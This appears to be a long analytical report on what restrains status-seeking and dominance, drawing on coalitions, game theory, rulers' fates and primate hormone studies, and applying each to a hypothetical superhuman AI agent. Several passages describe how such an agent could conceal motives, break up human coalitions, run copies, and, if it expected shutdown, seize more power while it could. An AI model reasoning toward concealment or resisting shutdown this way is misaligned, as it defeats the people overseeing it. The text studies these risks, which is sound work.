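The model leaves out a lot. Only a few people can get within reach of one man at once, unless they have weapons that work at a distance. Real attackers run away, change sides or disagree about whom to attack, and real tyrants have bodyguards. The model also reduces strength to a single number, although someone may be weak in a fight and brilliant at setting his enemies against each other. It assumes a lone target as well. If an artificial agent could run a thousand copies of itself, each with a *q* of 25, the square law would work in its favour too. Their combined strength would be 25 × 1,000², and it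 would take more than 5,000 people to defeat them.

### When no coalition is large enough

In this model, a large enough crowd can beat anyone, but there are only about eight billion people, so a fighter with a *q* above 64 billion billion could defeat all of them at once. Coalitions would fail against much weaker fighters than that, because a coalition has to be small enough for its members to find each other, agree and act before the target can stop them. Six hunters can do this around a fire, but a million people couldn't keep the plan secret.

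Powerful people already work against this kind of cooperation. In *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, Joey Cheng (2020) describes how dominant individuals turn their allies against dissenters, restrict the flow of information and damage trust among their subordinates. A superhuman agent could do all of this better than any human, since by definition it outdoes humans at planning and deception. It could break up a conspiracy while the conspirators were still finding out whether they agreed. Leveling by force would then fail to restrain the agent, however many people wanted it.

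Boehm's survey cites early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland, who reported that a physically powerful shaman had repeatedly killed members of his own band. There were enough neighbours to kill him, but they were too frightened to try, and they treated him with great "respect". In this report's terms, he had dominance, but their respect did not amount to status.

### Less respect for people who want it

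A group can punish someone without force or a plan by ceasing to admire them. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, tested whether people lose respect for those who seem to want status. They asked 164 employed people to rate three coworkers each, then repeated the survey with 352 others. Coworkers who seemed to want status more received slightly less respect and admiration, with standardised coefficients of −0.12 and −0.14. The direction of cause is unclear, because people may also attribute selfish motives to colleagues they already dislike.

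Experiments deal with that problem. Choi and Anderson had 606 people read about a pleasant, hard-working colleague. Some read that a desire for status drove this colleague, others that a desire for achievement did, and the rest read nothing about motives. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the status seeker 4.79, the achiever 5.91 and the colleague without a stated motive 5.87. However, participants also read that the status seeker was more helpful when others would find out, which is itself a reason for distrust.

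A later experiment avoided this by showing participants only a new colleague's personality report. Participants rated him 4.09 if the report placed his desire for status above that of 96% of people, and 5.20 if above that of only 4%. When the report also described him as very team-oriented, the ratings were 5.00 and 5.42. People seem to object more to the selfishness they infer from ambition than to ambition itself. However, these colleagues were imaginary, and the effect was small among real coworkers, about whom people know much more.

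Groups also penalize people who overestimate the standing they already have. Cameron Anderson, Daniel Ames and Samuel Gosling reported in *Punishing Hubris* (2008) that group members liked such people less, saw them as disruptive and paid them less for their work. Most participants judged their own standing quite accurately, as one would expect if groups punish overestimates.

Cheng finds that coalitions form against people who dominate others, but rarely against people with prestige, whose status comes from admiration. Even strongly egalitarian foragers mostly let a good hunter keep his reputation and only stop him from using it to get extra meat or wealth. Cheng also describes a study of student project teams in which domineering members had a lot of influence at first but had lost their advantage by the fourth week, while respected members gained influence over four months.

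Withholding admiration could still have some effect on a superhuman agent. Force can't produce real admiration, so an agent that wanted it would have a reason not to bully anyone. But withholding it would not restrain an agent that wanted only obedience or was satisfied with displays of respect, and it would do little against one that hid its motives. Choi and Anderson cite earlier research showing that people already try to conceal their desire for status, and a superhuman agent would be better at concealing its own.

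Such an agent might not even need to pretend. If it could cure people's illnesses, it could offer more in exchange for their admiration than any human could, and people who refused to admire it might lose its help. Withholding admiration would then encourage the agent to gain status by being useful, but would not limit how much status it gained.

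## Fear of retaliation and the prospect of meeting again

A coalition takes some organising, but one injured person can hit back alone. He can also wait for a better moment, since people who live or work together will probably meet again. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), built a theory of politics on the danger that people pose to each other. His argument in chapters 13 and 14 runs roughly like this:

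1. People are nearly equal in strength. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy" with others.
2. Equal ability gives everyone an equal hope of getting what he wants.
3. Two people who want the same thing and can't both have it become enemies. They fight for gain, for safety and for reputation.
4. Nobody can win this fight for good, because someone can always kill the winner.
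5. Everyone therefore has a reason to seek peace, and to settle for as much freedom against others as he would allow them against himself.

The other steps depend on the first, the premise that people are roughly equal. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, and he took nearly everyone's contentment with their own share of wisdom as a sign of this.

Hobbes thought that people, though equal, would attack each other constantly without a government, often just to strike first. But because they are equal, nobody can win such a war, so even the strongest man gains by accepting a government. When discussing God's right to rule, Hobbes concluded that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

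### How the future restrains people

Most retaliation is much milder than murder. Suppose two scientists write a paper together every year, and each can share the credit or try to claim all of it. The numbers are what a year is worth to one of them.

| | Partner shares | Partner claims it all |
|---|---|---|
| **She shares** | 3 | 0 |
| **She claims it all** | 5 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the game from the experiment on shame. If they write only one paper, each does better by claiming the credit whatever the other does, so both claim it and get 1 each instead of 3.

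The prospect of next year's paper can change this. Suppose that each shares until the other cheats, and after that never shares again. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". Let *T* be the temptation to cheat (5), *R* the reward for sharing (3) and *P* the payoff once both have stopped sharing (1). Let *δ*, the discount factor, be how much she cares about next year compared with this year, from 0 for not at all up to 1 for equally. Sharing every year is worth

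*R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)*

and cheating now is worth

*T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)*.

Sharing is at least as good when

*δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)*.

Here the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so she will share if she cares about next year at least half as much as about this one. The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next year, so a colleague about to retire has less reason to behave well, even if he is patient.

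Now suppose she becomes famous. Students and grants come to her even if her old partner won't work with her, so a quarrel would leave her with 2.8 a year instead of 1. The threshold rises to 2/2.2, or about 0.91. If a quarrel would leave her with 3, the threshold is 1, and nobody who cares even slightly less about next year than about this one can reach it. The table shows the totals for a fairly patient person, with a *δ* of 0.9.

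| Her yearly payoff after a quarrel | Discount factor needed | Sharing forever | Cheating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | **30** | 14 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 30 | **30.2** |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | **32** |

In the last row, more patience doesn't make sharing the better choice. With a *δ* of 0.99, sharing is worth 300 and cheating 302. Cheating is always worth 2 more, because she gains 2 this year and loses nothing afterwards.

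Retaliation therefore restrains only people who are vulnerable to it. Patience gives more weight to what the other side can take away later, but nobody could take anything from a superhuman agent by force. The threat of retaliation would not make such an agent a reliable partner, even if it never aged and so had a long future to protect.

No other punishment would help her partner either, because he can't force her below 3. He could still accept a worse deal. If he lets her take all the credit every other year, she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. Both do better than they would after a quarrel, and a *δ* of 0.9 is high enough for both to keep the deal. But this works only because he still has something to offer her, which he wouldn't if she could get 5 a year without him.

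*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to humans and AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, each side's best strategy is to destroy or permanently disempower the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that the two sides could make many small, mutually beneficial trades. By the arithmetic above, this could work as long as an AI system would lose enough if the trading stopped. If it could do for itself everything humans had been doing for it, the prospect of future trade would no longer restrain it.

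### What happens to rulers who lose power

Heads of government have far more protection than scientists, but others can still retaliate against them, especially once they lose office. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) describes a dataset on the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, including what happened to each leader in the year after losing power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Unpunished | Exiled | Imprisoned | Killed |
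|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the country's own rules | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Against the rules, usually by force | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removed by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Coups happen more often in countries where politics is already dangerous, so the table doesn't show that a coup by itself causes the punishment. The punishment also isn't always revenge. Goemans (2008) points out in *Which Way Out?* that coup leaders have good reason to stop the man they overthrew from gathering supporters and coming back.

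Exile may not belong with prison and death as a punishment for losing power, because many exiled leaders come back. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa 2022) traced 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014 and found that 58% eventually returned home. Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus was president again five months after the coup that drove him out. The published version of this research, *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa 2025), reports that most exiled leaders return and resume power. But even if exile is not counted as a punishment, 38% of the leaders who lost power against the rules went to prison or died, compared with 2% of those who left under the rules.

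Fear of such a fate does not always stop people from seeking high office. Between 1908 and 1915, eight Haitian presidents in a row went into exile, went to prison or died violently. A mob dragged the last of them out of the French legation and tore him to pieces. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza suggest that staying out of office may have been no safer, since the ruling president might persecute his rivals anyway, and the presidency at least offered a chance to get rich.

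Some evidence suggests that insecurity restrains rulers once they are in office. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, studied leaders from 1919 to 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. This contradicts the popular theory that unpopular leaders start wars to distract the public.

Goemans's later study complicates this by separating peaceful removals from forced ones. Leaders who started an international conflict were less likely to lose office in either way, and the effect was stronger for forced removal. Uganda's dictator Idi Amin is an example of how this can work. In 1978 some of his own regiments revolted, and survivors fled into Tanzania. Amin sent soldiers after them and so began a war. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where there had been no fighting,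 and concluded that Amin's side had executed mutineers and tried to pass them off as battle casualties.

Fear can also keep a ruler fighting when he expects to lose. In Goemans's data, defeat in war made forced removal from office more likely but had no clear effect on peaceful removal. A leader who expects prison or death after a modest defeat may have little more to fear from a crushing one, so he may as well gamble on a late victory. Goemans uses this to explain why the German and Russian governments continued the First World War after they realised they were losing.

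A scientist who fears a quarrel can avoid it by sharing the credit, but a ruler who has committed serious crimes can't undo them and may have to stay in power to avoid punishment. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, found evidence of this in patterns of exile. Leaders who had presided over mass atrocities used to go into exile about as often as other leaders. Since 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, such leaders have been about six times less likely to do so. Muammar Gaddafi, for example, stayed in Libya until rebels killed him.

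Krcmaric's book *The Justice Dilemma* argues that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs wars. He expects the threat of prosecution to discourage leaders from committing atrocities because they know they would lose their escape route if they did. Retaliation thus restrains a ruler best while he still has something to gain by behaving well.

Some rulers protect themselves from retaliation in advance. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, found that outgoing dictators were less likely to be severely punished if they had imposed a constitution that stayed in force after the change to democracy. Like the scientist's fame, such a constitution makes retaliation less painful. It also makes leaving office less frightening, so it may help get a dictator out while reducing his punishment for what he did.

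All these rulers lost power because other people could remove them or enforce a rule that required them to leave. A superhuman agent would not have to fear losing power this way, so it would lack both the ruler's reason for caution and his reason for clinging to power. An agent that was very strong but not yet unbeatable could be in a position more like Amin's. If it expected humans to shut it down, it would have a reason to seize more power while it still could.

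### A world with several superhuman agents

If there were several superhuman agents and none could defeat the rest, Hobbes's first premise would be true again among *them*. Each would have to consider what the others might do to it, now and in the future.

Whether such a world would come about depends on how far ahead the first agent was and how fast it could improve itself. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a leader can pull away only if it doubles its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If training each successor takes three to six months, an agent with a lead of a few months won't get much further ahead. Beren therefore leans weakly against a runaway lead, but thinks an agent might learn to improve itself without training a successor each time.

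If there are several agents of similar strength, they might protect humans because enough of them care about humans, or because they fear each other.

The first possibility resembles policing. Beren compares a rogue agent to a criminal, whom a mostly cooperative society can contain as long as attack isn't much easier than defence. *The Polarity Problem* adds that humans might survive even if most of the agents were indifferent to them, because small states often gain influence by joining a larger alliance. If two groups of agents were evenly matched, even weak human allies could determine which group won.

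But policing takes effort, and Beren worries that agents that spend resources on humans will lose ground to agents that spend everything on growth, leaving fewer and weaker protectors over time. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that conflict becomes unavoidable if even one advanced agent gains by trying to seize power. The other agents might win, but humans could still suffer badly.

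The second possibility doesn't require any agent to care about humans. The economist Robin Hanson set it out in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Short people could probably kill all the tall people if they organised, but they would then have to wonder whether blond people would be next. Each attack on a weak group makes the next one easier to organise, so even people who gain from the first have reason to fear the second. Hanson thinks this helps explain why nobody robs and kills the retired, who no longer work.

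In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi applies this to a future in which humans live entirely off what they own. He says the other 49 American states could easily win a war for Alaska's wealth, worth about a trillion dollars. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the whole economy would suffer. If AI systems owned property under the same laws as humans, he argues, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

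A small calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that each agent owns property worth 100, and would gain *h* as its share of everything that humans own. Let *q* be the chance that robbing humans leads to later seizures in which the agent loses its own 100. An agent that cares only about its average result will leave humans alone if

*100q > h*.

If *h* is 20, the agent holds back only when *q* is above 20%, but if humans own much less and *h* is 1, it holds back whenever *q* is above 1%. So humans would be safer if they owned little that the agents wanted. Hanson likewise notes that a group has to be large enough to be worth robbing. (A risk-averse agent would hold back at a lower *q*.) But if *q* is zero, humans have no protection, however little they own.

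Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think *q* would be close to zero. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen. Superhuman agents could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours. They might also be able to check each other's intentions by inspecting each other's minds, or build a new agent together that they all trusted. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a trick.

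Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one agent dominates, if the agents can coordinate almost perfectly, or if they settle on a rule that only AI systems have rights. He doubts that the agents could easily check one another's promises, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. He also asks why the agents would form an alliance of AI systems only, when they could form many others, including some with humans.

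History partly supports each side. In the winter of 1884–85, the European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. These rivals had good reason to fear each other, but no African state was represented. Taking African land didn't make Belgians afraid of losing their own houses. On the other hand, Assadi notes that conquerors have rarely taken everything, and that some Indian royal families kept their lands under British rule until 1948.

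According to Assadi, conquerors tended to take more when the gap between the two sides was wider. His worst case is Tasmania, where British settlers met people who had been isolated for about 12,000 years. The settlers killed many of them in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concedes that this total seizure was plausibly in the settlers' interest. The gap between humans and superhuman agents could be wider still. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such agents to an invasive species because developers design AI systems to do what humans do.

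Assadi replies that the Tasmanians and the British met suddenly and shared no legal system, whereas Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach live under the same laws despite their very different abilities. He expects AI systems to join the human economy gradually. If they did, agents and humans might own shares in the same companies and hold each other's debts, and an agent could hardly cancel the human claims without casting doubt on its own. This is the best reason to think *q* would be well above zero. But the agents would have plenty of time, and could gradually separate their property from ours.

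*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, asks whether law is stable for reasons that would apply to any group of agents or because humans have traits such as empathy and conformism. If law depends on such traits, the agents would need some internal bound as well as fear among equals. The Berlin conference suggests that fear among equals can produce careful rules that do nothing to protect outsiders.

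Even if shared laws did protect human property, they wouldn't limit how far the agents ranked above us. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares humans in such a future to people who retire to a foreign country, where they can live comfortably but have little say. Agents with a strong status drive might also compete over humans. The European powers wanted colonies partly to gain prestige with one another, and the people they ruled suffered as a result.

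## What high rank costs the body

Reaching and keeping a high rank takes energy, time and sleep, even when nobody retaliates. The term *c(s)* represents this burden in the expression for how far a person will climb. The best measurements come from wild monkeys and apes, because researchers can watch the same animals for years and measure hormones in their droppings and urine.

### What hormones can show

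Glucocorticoids, including cortisol, are hormones that make stored energy available. The body releases more of them when it faces a challenge such as exertion, hunger or a threat. A short rise is useful, but levels that stay high for long can weaken the immune system. Researchers can't tell from a high reading alone whether hard work or fear caused it.

Testosterone builds muscle and can make aggressive behaviour more likely. *The costs of dominance* (Muehlenbein and Watts, 2010) explains that it also makes the body burn energy faster and can weaken its defences against infection. High testosterone suggests that an animal is putting resources into competition, but it isn't a measure of stress.

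T3 (triiodothyronine) is a thyroid hormone that helps set how fast the body uses energy, and it falls when energy is short. *Estimation of energetic condition in wild baboons using fecal thyroid hormone determination* (2018) reports lower T3 in female baboons during the dry season and in those that were pregnant or nursing. Social tension has little effect on T3, so researchers can use it to help tell why an animal's glucocorticoids are high. If T3 is low, the animal is probably short of energy, but if T3 is normal, social stress is more likely. C-peptide, which the body produces when it makes insulin, is another measure of energy balance, and low levels suggest that an animal is using more energy than it takes in.

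### The baboons of Amboseli

Researchers have followed individual baboons in the Amboseli area of Kenya since 1971. The males fight for rank. In *Life at the Top*, Laurence Gesquiere and colleagues (2011) measured hormones in the droppings of 125 adult males from five groups over nine years. Higher-ranking males had more testosterone and generally lower glucocorticoids. But the alphas, the top-ranked males, had higher glucocorticoids than males ranked second to eighth, and about the same as males ranked ninth to fourteenth.

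Males who held each of the top two ranks at different times had higher glucocorticoids when they were alpha, so the difference wasn't just due to the type of male that becomes alpha. Alphas and betas faced challenges from lower-ranking males at similar rates, and females groomed them about equally. But alphas had 17% more aggressive encounters and spent 29% more time guarding fertile females from other males. Gesquiere and colleagues therefore suspected that alphas were short of energy rather than worried. They also tested the popular hypothesis that high rank is stressful only when the hierarchy is unstable. Instability raised glucocorticoids in general but didn't change how they varied with rank.

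In *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons* (2021), Jordan Anderson, Rachel Johnston and colleagues tested whether high rank also makes males age faster. They built an epigenetic clock, which estimates age from chemical marks on DNA that change fairly regularly over a lifetime. Its typical error for males was less than a year. Alpha males appeared almost 11 months older than their actual age, a difference of about 11.5% of a male's expected adult lifespan. Rank had no such effect in females, who usually take a rank just below their mother's and don't have to fight for it.

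The effect on males seems to reverse when they lose rank. The team had two blood samples from each of 14 males, 13 of whom had changed rank in between. The males' estimated ages were higher, relative to their actual ages, when they ranked higher. One male went from eighteenth to first in about nine and a half months, and his estimated age rose by 2.6 years in that time. Two males had lower estimated ages in their second sample than in their first, and both were among those that had fallen furthest in rank.

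Ordinary ageing doesn't go backwards like this. Ryan and Kuzawa (2021), in *The temporary cost of dominance*, point out that the clock relies on immune cells in the blood, and that a male's immune function changes with his rank. The clock may therefore reflect a temporary change in immunity. The clock also showed no effect of early hardship or, in females, of weak social bonds, although both predict a shorter life in this population. Duke University's *Being a Ladies' Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* says that top-ranking males live shorter lives, but Anderson, Johnston and colleagues describe only a trend towards higher mortality.

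Gesquiere, Adjangba and colleagues (2025) compared glucocorticoids and the thyroid hormone T3 across ranks in *Energetic costs of social dominance in wild male baboons*, using 14 years of records on 204 males. Alphas had 6% higher glucocorticoids than other males and lower T3, so they seemed to be short of energy. Low-ranking males had more T3 than the high-ranking males below alpha but similar glucocorticoids, so they were probably under less physical strain and more social stress.

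To the team's surprise, alphas who threatened and pushed other males more often did not have higher glucocorticoids or lower T3. The biologist Susan Alberts, who helped lead the study, suggests that an established alpha may be able to scare rivals off by raising an eyebrow. Guarding females seems to be harder work. An alpha follows a fertile female for days and has to abandon the food he is digging up when she walks away. Males who spent more time guarding had higher glucocorticoids.

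However, guarding doesn't explain why alphas had low T3. ZME Science's *Alpha male baboons have high stress and shorter lives* reports that males who guarded more had higher T3, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Perhaps only males with energy to spare can guard for long. Gesquiere and colleagues still conclude that guarding partly explains the energetic cost of high status.

These harms don't seem to stop male baboons from trying to become alpha, since high rank is the best predictor of how many offspring a male will father. But alphas usually keep the position for a fairly short time, and they often get less access to fertile females than their rank would predict. In 2011, Gesquiere and colleagues suggested that the harm to alphas' health might be the reason. If so, it limits how long and how completely a male can dominate.

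### Costs at the top and at the bottom

High rank seems to strain the body in chimpanzees too, though not in quite the same way. Muehlenbein and Watts studied 22 adult males at Ngogo in Uganda. Higher-ranking males had more testosterone and carried more species of parasitic worm, but cortisol had no clear relationship with rank. The review *Minimally invasive biomarkers in human and non-human primate evolutionary biology* cites research in which high-ranking male chimpanzees had lower C-peptide than others across several seasons.

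Aggression may also put more stress on chimpanzees than on baboons. Wittig, Crockford and colleagues (2015), in *Single Aggressive Interactions Increase Urinary Glucocorticoid Levels in Wild Male Chimpanzees*, followed nine males in Uganda's Budongo Forest. On average, glucocorticoids were 12% above their earlier level after an aggressive encounter and 15% below it after a rest. The increase was larger in high-ranking males. Longer encounters did not clearly have a greater effect, which suggests that anxiety mattered more than physical effort, but the study covered only 14 cases.

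Guarding females doesn't always leave males short of energy either. In *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status*, Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues (2014) watched the top two males in each of three groups of long-tailed macaques in Sumatra, for 2,088 hours in total. Males ate less when they were guarding, especially less fruit, but they also climbed less, and their C-peptide, a marker of energy balance, didn't fall. High-ranking males also had no less C-peptide than low-ranking ones.

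In rhesus macaques, by contrast, C-peptide falls during the mating season, and it falls most in high-ranking males. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues think this is because rhesus macaques breed in one short season, so a male can build up fat beforehand and use it while he competes. A long-tailed macaque has to be ready to defend his rank all year, so he can't let his reserves run down.

Low rank is often more stressful than high rank. Cunliffe (2016), in *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, reviews evidence that subordinate male primates typically have higher resting stress levels than dominant ones once a hierarchy is established. Winning a high position can be physically exhausting, but a male can sometimes keep it with little more than a look. In experiments with female rhesus macaques, researchers put together groups of unrelated animals, in which those introduced later took lower ranks.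 The dominant females harassed the newcomers, whose cortisol then stayed high. Because the order of arrival determined rank, low rank probably caused the stress rather than the reverse.

Stress at the bottom of a hierarchy doesn't limit status striving and, if anything, gives an animal another reason to climb. Harm to the body can limit striving only if it increases with rank, as it seems to when a baboon moves from second place to first.

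### People in high positions

People in high positions often have less cortisol than other people. In *Leadership Is Associated with Lower Levels of Stress*, Sherman, Lee and colleagues (2012) found that leaders, including military officers and government officials, had lower cortisol and reported less anxiety than people who weren't leaders. In a second study, leaders with more power had lower cortisol and less anxiety, and their greater sense of control explained much of the difference. People who stay calm under pressure may be more likely to be promoted, so these comparisons don't show that leadership reduces stress.

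Officers and officials also have formal authority, which might protect them from stress. The Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, have influential men but nobody who can give orders to other adult men. *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers* (von Rueden, Trumble and colleagues, 2014) compared political influence with cortisol in the morning urine of 103 men. To measure influence, the researchers showed men in four villages photographs of their neighbours and asked whose voice carried the most weight in community debates.

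The most influential quarter of men had cortisol levels about half a standard deviation lower than the least influential quarter, after adjustment for age, body size and income. The most influential men also had a slightly lower rate of respiratory infection, 13% compared with 16% for all men. They were no less likely to have skin infections or intestinal parasites.

Influential men were involved in more conflicts than others, but they also had more partners to share food and work with. Having more partners accounted for about a third of the link between influence and cortisol. Losing influence seemed to be stressful. Among 19 men whose influence had declined over four years, those who had lost more had higher cortisol.

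Higher income, however, went with higher cortisol. Von Rueden and colleagues suggest that men who earn more may compare themselves with richer people in town, or that money may damage their relationships at home. *Not All Stress Is the Same* (Jud, Baettig and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar result for Garisakang men in Papua New Guinea. But the evidence on wealth is mixed. *Do wealth and inequality associate with health in a small-scale subsistence society?* cites a study of 13 Tsimane villages in which people wealthier than their neighbours reported better health.

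In healthy people, cortisol is high on waking and falls during the day, but Jud and colleagues explain that long-lasting stress a person can't control can lower the morning level. A single morning sample could therefore make an exhausted man look relaxed. Such stress is less likely to explain the results for influential Tsimane men, because they had fewer respiratory infections and those over 40 also had lower blood pressure.

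There is little evidence here that high rank harms people's health, and some that it goes with better health. This fits the contrast between male and female baboons, since a respected villager or an appointed official doesn't have to win a fight to keep his position. But cortisol doesn't measure how much energy it takes to hold a position. According to the biomarker review, researchers have suggested using C-peptide to study human status but have not yet done so directly.

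### Fatigue and limited attention

A person or animal seeking high rank has only one body. A male macaque can guard only one female at a time, and a politician can't speak in two towns at once. Both also have to sleep. These limits matter more as a person rises, because there are more people to please and more rivals to watch. They probably explain why some people turn down promotions, although someone who dislikes the hours may also dislike the work.

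Rulers usually get around this by delegating. Suppose a ruler can supervise ten deputies, each of whom can supervise ten more, and so on. Suppose also that people at each level carry out 90% of what the person above them wants and use the rest of their effort for their own purposes.

| Layers below the ruler | People under the ruler | Share of the ruler's wishes carried out in the lowest layer |
|---|---|---|
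| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 110 | 81% |
| 3 | 1,110 | 73% |
| 6 | 1,111,110 | 53% |

A ruler with limited attention can still command more than a million people through six layers of subordinates, but he has to depend on them. Deputies have their own ambitions, and guards strong enough to protect a ruler are usually strong enough to remove him. Fatigue makes coalitions and retaliation more effective, because a ruler who has to sleep must trust somebody to keep watch.

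### An agent that can copy itself

An artificial agent has no adrenal glands and doesn't need sleep. It may be able to run a thousand copies of itself to watch a thousand people. It also has less need of ambitious deputies if its copies share its goals. If each layer carried out 99% of the instructions from above, about 94% of the agent's instructions would still be carried out after six layers. Bodily limits would not restrain a competitor that effort and age didn't wear down, and this is nearly true of such an agent.

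A superhuman agent would still have to pay for the chips and electricity that each copy of it needs. But high rank can bring in the money to buy more of both, whereas it can't give a human ruler more hours in the day.

Suppose that each position the agent holds brings in 3 and costs 1 to guard. The agent then gains from every position it adds, however many it already has. It will stop only if positions become more expensive to guard as their number grows, for example because the copies have to coordinate. If each pair of positions adds a cost of 0.01, the *n*th position costs

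*1 + 0.01(n − 1)*

and the agent stops at about 200. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, it stops at about 2,900. This limit depends on the price of computing, which a superhuman agent could probably bring down. And 200 positions might already include every one worth having.

The agent would also depend on machines that wear out. Until it had robots that could repair its power stations, it would have a reason to keep human technicians healthy and willing to help, though not to treat them as equals.

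Humans could perhaps exhaust an agent that was short of chips by challenging it in thousands of places at once. But overloading an opponent is a way of winning, so by definition it would not work against a superhuman agent.

Guarding a position would again take a lot of effort if the agent had rivals of similar strength, and its own copies might become rivals. Two copies that spent a year in different jobs might come to want different things. If each wanted admiration for *itself*, they could compete for the same position. An agent with a strong status drive might therefore be reluctant to copy itself, or might make copies that lacked the drive.

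Finally, the agent could not use the same computing for two things at once. If it wanted to study galaxies as well as be admired, it might leave some positions unguarded to free computing for astronomy. This restraint would be stronger if it cared more about astronomy, and would weaken as it acquired enough computing for both.

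## Age, parenthood and death

Age changes how much energy an animal has for competition and what else it could usefully do with that energy. Life-history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology, studies how living things divide limited energy among growth, bodily repair and reproduction. *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort* explains that reproduction includes both mating effort, such as competing with rivals, and parenting effort. A male who spends energy on a fight can't also use it to feed his young or heal a wound.

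The best way to divide energy among growth, competition for mates and care of young changes over a lifetime. A young male would lose most fights, so he does well to grow first. At full strength he may gain most by competing for mates, but once he has dependent young, he may gain more by keeping them alive. In old age he wins fewer fights, but he also loses fewer years if he dies in one.

A little arithmetic shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that a man wins a fight with probability *w*, and that winning gives him a benefit *B*, counted in surviving children. If he loses, he dies with probability *d*. Dying would cost him *F*, the children he might still have and the help he could give to those he has already. The fight pays when

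*wB > (1 − w)dF*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *B* at 1 and *d* at 0.2.

| | *w* | *F* | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young man without children | 0.5 | 3 | **0.50** | 0.30 |
| The same man with two small children | 0.5 | 6 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| Old man who fights for himself | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | **0.18** |
| Old man with guards who fight for him | 0.5 | 1 | **0.50** | 0.10 |

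A young man with children has a reason to stop fighting, and so does an old man who has grown weak. But if guards can make up for the old man's weakness, he has more to gain from a fight, on balance, than the young man did.

Wild chimpanzees fit this outline fairly well. Males put the most effort into reproduction between the ages of about 15 and 35, whereas females, who raise the young alone, sustain their effort throughout adulthood. *Sex differences in health burdens across the lifespan in wild chimpanzees* (Lonsdorf, Stanton and colleagues, 2025) analysed 16 years of health records from three communities in Tanzania and Uganda. Males were injured more often than females, especially in middle age, and had more signs of ill health throughout adulthood. Lonsdorf and colleagues conclude that males prioritise reproduction over looking after their bodies. However, some of the injuries came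 from falls, and earlier research on the Amboseli baboons found little difference between the sexes on most measures of health.

### Killings by age

Homicide records are some of the clearest evidence that violent competition among men eases with age. In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, Wilson and Daly reasoned that dangerous contests should appeal most to the age and sex that faced the fiercest competition for mates during human evolution, and also to individuals who seemed likely to remain childless. They called the resulting pattern the "young male syndrome" and looked for it in Detroit's 1972 homicides.

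Farsang and Kocsor (2016) recount in *The Young Male Syndrome Revisited* that unemployed and unmarried young men were greatly overrepresented among both the killers and the victims. Many of the men had been fighting to avoid losing face.

*Understanding and Preventing Violence, Volume 2* (National Academies, 1994) summarizes how often men and women of different ages kill unrelated people of their own sex, a measure that leaves out most domestic murders. The men's rate rises steeply at ages 15 to 19, doesn't ease until 40 to 44, and comes close to the women's rate only at 50 to 54 or later. The women's rate hardly changes with age, apart from a slight rise at 20 to 24.

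These figures don't isolate the effect of age. A man of 22 is more likely than a man of 45 to be single, out of work and out at night among other young men. Marriage might calm men down, but calmer men might also be more likely to marry. By 45, some of the most violent men are in prison or dead. Homicide is also so extreme that its decline with age is weak evidence about milder forms of competition, especially among women, who rarely kill each other at any age.

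### Testosterone before and after fatherhood

Hormones might explain part of the change. In 1990, the biologist John Wingfield and his colleagues proposed the "challenge hypothesis", which says that testosterone in male birds rises when they compete for mates and territory, and falls when they care for their young. Experiments support the idea that testosterone affects both behaviours. Male sparrows injected with testosterone competed more and fed their chicks far less often, while those given a drug that blocks it did the opposite.

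The best-known test in humans is a 2011 study by the anthropologist Lee Gettler and three colleagues. They measured testosterone in 624 men aged 21 in and around Cebu City in the Philippines, and again about four and a half years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Fatherhood depletes testosterone, study finds* reported these changes:

| | Morning testosterone | Evening testosterone |
|---|---|---|
| 162 single men who became fathers with partners | −26% | −34% |
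| Those whose baby was less than a month old | −43% | −49% |
| 257 men who stayed single and childless | −12% | −14% |

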